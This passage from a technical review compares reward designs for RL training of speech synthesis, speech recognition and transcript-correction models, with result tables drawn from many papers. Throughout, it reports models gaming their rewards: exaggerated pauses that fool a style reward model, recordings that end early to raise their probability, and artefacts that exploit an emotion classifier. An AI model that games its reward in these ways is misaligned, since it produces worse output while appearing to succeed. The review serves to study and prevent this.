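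They don't explain why the output grew, but it may be because slow speech is easier to transcribe. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) reports that a base model with a low WER also spoke more slowly than real people, which made its speech easier to recognise. Kana would strengthen the incentive to speak slowly, because the recogniser has to identify each sound and can rely less on word knowledge. Edit distance does little to prevent this, since pauses and slow speech add no characters to a transcript.

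The study covers one fairly small model, with half a billion parameters. It doesn't report reading accuracy for the versions trained without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty lowered accuracy while keeping length normal.

### Recordings that end early

A different proxy had the opposite effect on length. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a text-to-speech model from skipping, repeating and mispronouncing words. They had found that the model made more errors when it was uncertain, so they used its own probability for the audio as the reward, without a transcript. During some training runs, the output suddenly became much shorter and the recordings broke off early.

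This is unsurprising, because shorter recordings tend to be more probable. A synthesis model builds audio from short units called tokens, and the probability of a recording is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a recording of 50 tokens is about 190 times as probable as one of 100. The researchers also sharpened the reward by raising it to a power greater than one. With a power of two, the ratio grows to about 38,000. Stopping mid-sentence is improbable, which normally offsets the advantage of short recordings, but training can weaken this effect.

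Liu and colleagues sharpened the reward gradually and used a learning rate that rose at first and then fell. The collapse in length was more likely with a fixed learning rate. The evidence for gradual sharpening is weaker, because training seemed, if anything, steadier without it. The final models kept to the text much better. On difficult Chinese sentences, one cut the character error rate from 8.16% to 6.28% with the usual way of choosing tokens.

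An edit-distance reward would have penalised these early endings, because every missing word counts as a deletion. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026) warns that rewarding probability alone can favour silence or repetition, so it adds an edit-distance reward of one minus the WER.

### Pauses that fooled a reward model

A reward that combines an edit distance with a second score can still fail when the second score is easy to exploit. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Cantonese voice for older adults. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 short passages twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once like a newsreader. The researchers trained a reward model to distinguish the first style from other speech. They combined its score with a syllable error rate, which treats homophones as correct, and used a KL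 penalty with weight 0.1.

Eight people aged 66 to 83 rated how much they liked the results, from 1 to 5.

| Speech | Silence | Total length | Syllable errors | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' recordings | 5.4 s | 19.3 s | 13.8% | 3.45 |
| Before reward training | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 9.9% | 3.55 |
| Fixed reward model | 11.5 s | 27.6 s | 11.6% | 2.70 |
| Updated reward model, first stage | 6.0 s | 20.6 s | 8.3% | 3.54 |
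| Updated reward model, both stages | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 7.5% | 3.78 |

The professionals spoke slowly, and the model learned to exaggerate this with long pauses. In two examples, the reward model gave the synthetic recordings 3.50 and 3.67 but the real one only 2.67. The syllable error rate also got worse, so the style score probably drove training in the wrong direction.

Han and colleagues fixed the problem by retraining the reward model on the voice's output. They added these recordings to the model's training data, ranked below the professionals' speech but above the original bad examples, and repeated this five times. This removed most of the extra pauses. A second stage with new texts raised the rating above its starting point.

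The KL penalty here had a larger weight than in the Japanese study but still did not prevent the pauses. The two weights are not directly comparable because the models, rewards and training lengths differ. A weight that works for one reward may therefore be useless for another, so it needs to be tested with each reward.

The professionals' own recordings had the most syllable errors in the table. Natural speech is evidently harder for this recogniser to transcribe than synthetic speech, so lowering the error rate does not make a voice sound more human.

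### Restraints and extra scores

Training against an edit distance sometimes does little damage. In *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300 bps Communication Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a system that compresses speech for very slow connections, such as satellite links. A reward based on WER cut the WER from 4.64% to 3.55%, and the average listener rating rose from 3.98 to 4.06. They used a second training term, rather than a KL penalty, to keep the sound close to the original. Removing this term lowered PESQ, an automatic measure of quality, from 1.87 to 1.83 and left the WER almost unchanged.

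The paper also tests a reward based on PER. This version had the lowest WER (3.51%) and the highest UTMOS, another automatic measure, but also the lowest PESQ (1.79). The paper reports no listening test for it, so we can't tell which measure was right.

Developers of newer voices often reward several qualities at once. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combines a reward for accurate content with scores for length, variety and the timing of pauses, and adds a KL penalty. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for emphasis, citing the Korean study among others. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) gives no reward to a recording whose CER exceeds a limit, and gives any other recording its style score minus a penalty for errors. This stops a model from compensating for garbled words with a lively delivery.

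A model can learn to exploit each added score too. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that a model trained to score well on an emotion classifier produced mouth clicks and harsh consonants. Listeners' ratings for emotion rose from 3.52 to 3.65, while their ratings for naturalness fell from 3.72 to 3.61, a drop within the margin of error. Training with a classifier that was harder to exploit improved both ratings.

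Automatic quality scores can also fail to show the damage. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained a noise-removal system without a KL penalty to raise a predicted quality rating. The rating rose by 0.26 and PESQ fell by 0.23, but two other quality predictors, UTMOS and NISQA, also rose. They ran no listening test either, and PESQ is itself unreliable once a system trains on it. The Japanese researchers relied on UTMOS and a similar predictor to show that their voice still sounded good, so a loss of naturalness like the one in the Korean study could have gone unnoticed.

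### How far this applies to text correction

A text corrector can't speak in a monotone or pause for too long. A speech system can take twice as long to say "play love by wale" without changing the transcript, but a corrector that writes the request twice adds eleven phonemes, which lowers its similarity to the reference from 1 to 0.5. Stopping after "play love" lowers it to 0.55. A reference-based phonetic reward therefore directly discourages both repetition and stopping early, although edit distance doesn't prevent all extra words. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026), a recogniser trained on CER inserted more words than one trained on WER.

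The more important difference is that a synthesis model is given the words it has to say. In the Korean study, the wording became slightly more accurate as the voice got worse. None of these experiments shows a model changing the meaning of a sentence, which is the main danger in correction. They also didn't test whether listeners misunderstood the speech.

In text correction too, small differences decide training when the main score is tied. With homophones, for example, a second reward alone would determine whether GRPO favours "blew my mind" or "blue my mind". A reward for fluent English would correctly favour "blew". But if the G2P tool treats the rapper's name, Wale, as a homophone of "whale", a reward for common words could make the corrector write "whale" every time.

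Such a mistake would be harder to notice than those in the speech studies. Doubled length shows up on a chart during training, and a listener hears a flat voice at once. A corrector that turns "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that" produces a fluent sentence of nearly the same length. A KL penalty may not help much. It discourages outputs that were improbable at the start of training, such as speech at half speed, but a corrector may already be quite likely to write "didn't", especially if the recogniser wrote it first.

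## Other rewards for transcription and how they compare

Researchers have tried several other rewards, mostly for training recognisers but sometimes for training text correctors. Results from one don't carry over directly to the other, because a recogniser has the recording as input while a text corrector has only the recognised text. A reward can therefore strengthen the link a recogniser makes between audio and words, but it can only influence which changes a text corrector makes.

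### Counting errors against a reference

At Amazon, Shivakumar and colleagues compared three rewards for training a recogniser: minus the WER, minus the raw number of word errors, and an exact-match reward of 1 for a perfect transcript and 0 otherwise. All three need reference transcripts. The researchers used about 88,000 hours of transcribed speech, first for ordinary training and then for GRPO. The table gives the WER of their smaller model. The training data did not include the meetings.

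| Reward | Mixed recordings | Audiobooks | European Parliament | Meetings, headsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 5.48% | 10.12% | 56.0% |
| WER | 21.5% | 5.49% | 9.47% | 20.0% |
| Raw error count | 21.5% | 5.64% | 9.51% | 22.8% |
| Exact match | 22.3% | 5.62% | 9.76% | 20.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of up to 18.4%, comes from the larger model on German speeches in the European Parliament, where the WER fell from 10.9% to 8.89%. Across all five languages in that test, the gain was 7%. On audiobooks, the larger model got slightly worse.

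The WER and raw-count rewards should have had the same effect, since dividing by the reference length doesn't change GRPO's advantages. If the researchers used their published formula and changed nothing else, the gaps between those two rows, which reach almost three points on the meetings, are chance variation between training runs.

Exact match did clearly worse on the mixed recordings, probably because many groups of outputs contained no perfect transcript to learn from. On the meetings, it did as well as the WER reward. Most of the improvement there came from fewer hallucinations. Before GRPO, the smaller model inserted 38 words for every 100 spoken, and the WER reward cut this to about 3.

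Unlike a phonetic reward, these rewards penalise homophone errors such as "blue my mind". But they still treat a missing "not" like any other error and give no credit for near misses such as "bockay" for "bouquet".

A character-based reward does give that credit. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* compares it with a word-based reward for training a recogniser to transcribe customers' calls to banks. Training used 25 hours of synthetic speech and one hour of real calls, all with transcripts. Some versions added a length reward, which fell as the difference in length between the output and the reference transcript grew.

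| Reward | WER | CER | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 16.8% | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| WER and length | 17.4% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| CER | 18.5% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| CER and length | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.2% |
| WER and CER | 18.3% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| All three | 17.3% | 11.7% | 4.7% |

The WER reward alone had the lowest WER, but only narrowly. The CER reward alone did worse than the WER reward even on CER. Adding the length reward improved results with the CER reward but worsened them with the WER reward, for no obvious reason. Each row comes from a single run, and with the WER reward, using 54 hours of synthetic speech instead of 25 raised the WER to 20.3%. That change is larger than any difference in the table, so the ranking is only weak evidence that a word-level reward is better than a character-level one.

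Using a reward at all made much more difference. With 54 hours of synthetic speech and no real calls, ordinary training gave a WER of 36.7% and the WER reward gave 22.1%. The model with ordinary training sometimes wrote tens or hundreds of extra words after a short utterance.

### Rules for hallucinations and keywords

Extra rules can make the most serious errors count for more. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds two rules to a reward of one minus the WER for a recogniser at Alibaba. One sets the reward to −1 if the output contains repetitions, invented text or a translation. The other rewards the recogniser for writing the keywords the speaker said and no others.

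They also chose training recordings to match. Some were difficult, with several recognisers producing conflicting or repetitive transcripts, some lasted over 20 seconds, and some contained names, brands or technical terms.

| Reward rules | Training recordings | WER, short audio | WER, long audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 10.25% | 6.35% |
| WER | Random | 10.17% | 6.63% |
| WER and hallucinations | Random | 10.14% | 6.54% |
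| WER and hallucinations | Difficult and long | 10.01% | 6.25% |
| All rules | All kinds | 9.71% | 6.03% |

On long audio, the WER reward alone made the recogniser slightly worse, and the hallucination rule reversed little of that decline. Better training recordings helped more. Both the rules and the recordings change in the last row, so it doesn't isolate the keyword rule's effect.

Gao and colleagues credit the keyword rule and data with reducing hallucinations, because insertions on long audio fell from 2.69% to 0.86% in the last row. But WER fell by only 0.22 points. Either substitutions rose from 2.7% to 4.4%, which the paper doesn't mention, or the insertion figure is a misprint.

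The hallucination rule can also raise the reward for a very bad output. An output with a WER of 300% scores −2 under the WER reward, and the rule changes that to −1.

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RLBR*, gave a Microsoft recogniser a list of rare words to watch for and counted errors in those words again:

reward = −(edits in the whole text + λ × edits in the listed words)

On the harder of two audiobook tests, with 500 irrelevant words added to each list, the error rate on listed words that speakers said was 5.17% after ordinary training. Plain edit distance (λ = 0) cut this to 4.06%, and λ = 5 cut it to 3.74%, so most of the gain came without the extra weight. A weight of 1 was no better than none. Ren and colleagues also found that counting edits in characters rather than words improved results by only 0.03 points in each of two tests, so partial credit for near misses again made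 little difference.

They also added the reference transcript to each GRPO group as if the model had written it. Suppose the model's only two outputs are "play magic dragons", with one word error, and "play maj and dragons", with two. GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1, although it is wrong. Adding the reference, "play imagine dragons", lowers that advantage to 0 and gives the reference +1.22. In one test, this lowered the error rate on listed words from 1.36% to 1.22%. The same method would work with a phonetic reward that uses a reference.

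Unlike a phonetic reward, a keyword reward can give important words extra weight, though someone has to choose them. Both teams concentrated on names and rare or technical terms, but a team worried about errors that reverse a sentence's meaning could also list "not" and "didn't". A keyword reward introduces the risk that the recogniser will write listed words nobody said. Ren and colleagues' extra penalty covers only listed words in the reference, so wrongly inserting another word from the list carries only the usual insertion penalty. In their tests, errors on unlisted words barely changed.

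### Mixing local and sentence-level rewards

In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser for very noisy audio on about 2.4 million clips with simulated noise, echo and dropouts. They noticed that its errors were mostly single wrong words when the WER was below 30%, but that above 30% it tended to skip or invent whole phrases. They therefore combined two rewards and changed the balance between them at 30% WER.

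The local reward is lenient about substitutions with similar spelling:

local reward = correct words / (correct words + hard errors + 0.4 × soft errors)

A substitution is soft if the two words have a character similarity of at least 0.5. Every other error is hard. The sentence-level reward is the average of two scores, one for how many of the reference's words appear in the right order and one for having the right length.

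The local reward gets three quarters of the weight when the WER is below 30%, and the sentence-level reward gets three quarters when it is above. This mixture makes up 60% of the total reward. The other 40% is one minus the WER, which the program sets to zero if the output repeats itself too much.

Applying these rules to the sentence "the project deadline is not flexible" gives the following rewards. Each output has one word error.

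| Output | Reward | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| the project deadline is now flexible | 0.89 | Reversed |
| the project deadline is not variable | 0.85 | Almost none |
| the project deadline is flexible | 0.83 | Reversed |

"Now" shares two of its three letters with "not", so it counts as a soft error. Partial credit for spelling therefore causes the same problem as partial credit for sound.

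The mixed reward still helped a little on average, though much less than the ordinary training before it. Ordinary training on the simulated recordings lowered the recogniser's WERs on two noisy test sets from 8.94% and 9.45% to 7.59% and 8.12%. From there, training with a reward for WER alone gave 7.62% and 7.98%, while the full reward gave 7.35% and 7.64%. Removing the sentence-level part of the reward did the most harm.

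Xie and colleagues then replaced the mixed part of the reward with a score from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The WERs were similar, at 7.51% and 7.71% compared with 7.53% and 7.64% for the rule-based reward, but each training step took 62 seconds instead of 20. The paper reports a WER of 7.53% for the rule-based reward in this comparison and 7.35% elsewhere, and this unexplained gap is larger than either difference between the language model and the rule-based reward.

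WER is also the wrong test for a judge, because the advantage of the best judges is that they agree with people more often than edit distances do. In a separate evaluation by a language model, the score for missing content fell from 11.6 to 5.9 during reward training, while WER hardly changed. The researchers did not run this evaluation on the recogniser trained with the judge, so it is unknown whether the slower reward preserved more of the meaning. Training with a judge also carries the risk seen with BLEURT, that the model learns to write text the judge overrates.

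### Training a recogniser without transcripts

All these rewards need a reference transcript, which is expensive for real recordings. Ling and Ye (2025), in *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback*, used recordings without one. For each recording, a Microsoft recogniser wrote several transcripts, and a program scored them:

reward = log-probability from a language model + λ × log-probability from the recogniser

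The language model, Phi-4-mini, received a short description of the situation, such as "Generate a message for ordering at Starbucks." Its part of the reward is higher for text that suits the situation, and the recogniser's part is higher for text that fits the audio.

The usual method for such recordings is self-training, in which a recogniser learns from its own most probable transcripts. The table shows the error rate on important words such as names and numbers. In the "best transcript" method, the recogniser trains only on the transcript with the highest reward.

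| Training | Food orders | Voice commands | Written numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 17.0% | 52.1% | 29.0% |
| Self-training | 14.4% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 22.2% |
| Reward, best transcript | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Reward, GRPO | 14.2% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 18.2% |

The lowest average error is 21% below that of self-training, but the reduction varies a lot by task. Errors halved on voice commands but fell by only 4% on food orders. Ling and Ye suggest that the recogniser never produced some of the rare food names during training, so it had no correct transcript to learn from.

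The description of the situation was essential for food orders. Shortening it to "Generate a message." brought the error rate back to 14.4%, the same as with self-training, so a general preference for fluent English added nothing in that test.

Unlike a phonetic reward based on the recognised text, this reward doesn't automatically favour the recogniser's first transcript. It can also distinguish homophones, though it may score a common word such as "whale" higher than a name such as Wale. Like the probability reward for text-to-speech, it tends to favour short outputs, so dropping "not" could raise the reward unless the recogniser's part of it falls by more. Ling and Ye write that their reward avoids reward hacking, but they trained for only three passes through the data and report no test for reward hacking.

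They also asked the same language model to correct the recogniser's transcripts of food orders. This didn't require training the recogniser, and it gave a slightly lower error rate on important words (13.5% against 13.8%) but a slightly higher overall WER (8.5% against 8.2%). Correcting transcripts requires running the language model on every request, while the reward uses it only during training.

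### Rewards for text correctors

When a text corrector trains on closeness to a reference, copying an error can still earn a high score. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG*, avoided this by comparing the output with the input as well. Their corrector repairs questions that contain typing, scanning or speech recognition errors. The reward uses d, the normalised character edit distance from a human correction:

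- An exact match scores 2.
- An output closer to the correction than the input was scores (1 − d) + (1 − d)².
- An output further away scores −d.
- An output at the same distance, such as a copy of a faulty question, scores 0.

The next table applies this to "play maj and dragons", which should be corrected to "play imagine dragons". It compares the GRPO advantages with those from a plain reward of 1 − d.

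| Output | d | QuestionRAG reward | Advantage | Advantage with 1 − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play imagine dragons | 0 | 2.00 | +1.16 | +1.05 |
| play magic dragons | 0.15 | 1.57 | +0.77 | +0.48 |
| play maj and dragons | 0.25 | 0 | −0.65 | +0.10 |
| play pop music | 0.70 | −0.70 | −1.28 | −1.63 |

The plain reward makes the uncorrected copy slightly more likely, while the QuestionRAG reward makes it much less likely. If the question was already correct, copying it scores 2 and any change scores below 0, which should discourage unnecessary edits. A phonetic reward could use the same rules with phonemes in place of characters.

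But they would not make it sensitive to meaning. If the speaker said "I did look at that" and the recogniser wrote "I didn't look at that", copying the error scores 0. "I looked at that" keeps the meaning but scores −0.33, because it is further from the exact words. The rules also give a large reward to "magic", which is closer to the right spelling but still names the wrong band.

On questions from a commercial system, the CER was 16.1% before correction, 11.2% after ordinary training and 9.0% after GRPO. The improvement from GRPO can't all be attributed to the reward, because GRPO used another 7,000 human corrections and ordinary training used only about 1,000. Qiu and colleagues also report far fewer unnecessary changes, but they don't count them separately. About 90% of their test questions needed correcting, so the CER is weak evidence of how the model treats correct ones.

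Agreement between a model's own corrections could replace some of the human work. In CEC-Zero, the Chinese spelling corrector, half the reward is for agreement and half is for similarity to the clean sentence. To measure agreement, Lin and colleagues had the model write four corrections of each sentence. A program turned them into vectors, found the largest cluster and rewarded each correction for being close to that cluster's centre. The researchers call the method "zero-supervision" because nobody labels errors, but the similarity half needs the clean sentence.

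A reward based only on agreement between the model's outputs would need no reference, so it could be used on real recognised text. But if three of the four outputs are "play maj and dragons", they form the largest cluster, and the correct "play imagine dragons" gets the lowest reward. Training would then reinforce the model's most common mistake. Agreement was still useful as a supplement to the similarity reward, raising the F1 score by about 1.5 points in Lin and colleagues' tests.

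The similarity half can detect a wrong homophone if the vectors differ enough. On customer service messages, the larger model's F1 on homophone errors rose from 90.8% to 96.4%. The smaller corrector's F1 ranged from 84% to 91% across six models used to produce the vectors, and was highest with the model that best matched human ratings of similarity. Lin and colleagues also offer a proof that the reward identifies valid corrections, but it assumes that every valid correction is closer to the clean sentence than every invalid one. A missing "not" can easily violate this assumption.

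### Using sound to limit the choices

Qiu and colleagues also used sound, but not in the reward. Their search for background information included questions and names with similar pinyin, and their instructions limited the model to corrections that sounded the same or nearly the same. The model then used context to choose among them. The reward does not favor the closest-sounding correction, so it encourages copying less than a phoneme reward would.

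The G-SPIN system in *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* applies this idea to single words. A language model first flags up to five words that look improbable in the sentence. A network trained on similarities between phoneme sequences then proposes pieces of similar-sounding words, and the program assembles them into candidates. A second language model picks the candidate that best fits the sentence or keeps the original word.

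G-SPIN needs a pronunciation tool and one round of training for the phoneme network in each language, but no reference transcripts or reward training. In English tests with added noise, it cut the WER from 60% to 32%, compared with 39% for a method in which language models rewrote the text without a phonetic filter. Using 20 proposals from the network worked better than using 10, but 30 were worse because they included too many poor matches.

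The improvement depended on the type of error. WER fell from 40% to 15% on 200 examples with similar-sounding substitutions, but only from 73% to 71% on 200 examples with missing words. A filter that replaces words one at a time has nothing to replace when the recogniser has left a word out.

Homophones are less of a problem for G-SPIN than for a phonetic reward, because G-SPIN uses context to choose between candidates. But it has to detect an error before it can fix it, so it would probably miss errors that make sense in context, such as "I didn't look at that", which contains no improbable word. The tests used very poor transcripts, so it is hard to judge how often G-SPIN would damage a good one.

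*DeRAGEC* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) searched a database of three million entries for the ten that sounded most like each name in the recognised text. A language model then chose among them before correcting the transcript. The experiments varied the information the model was given about each candidate. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1, and its last column gives the share of names in voice commands that were correct.

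| Information about candidates | WER, general sentences | WER, voice commands | Names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.7% | 8.9% | 78.7% |
| Names only | 6.5% | 6.5% | 80.7% |
| Similarity in sound | 6.6% | 6.0% | 82.8% |
| Definition | 6.5% | 7.2% | 69.7% |
| Sound and definition | 6.5% | 6.2% | 81.5% |
| Both, with explained examples | 6.0% | 5.9% | 83.8% |

On voice commands, giving the model definitions without sound scores made results worse overall. A short command gives little context, so many names may seem suitable. Sound scores helped on voice commands but not on general sentences. The best results came from giving the model both definitions and sound scores, along with five examples that explained why one candidate was right.

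This method needs no training either, but it needs a database that contains the name. On general sentences, the search included the right name among its candidates about 84% of the time. Filtering kept nearly all of those names but could not recover the ones the search missed.
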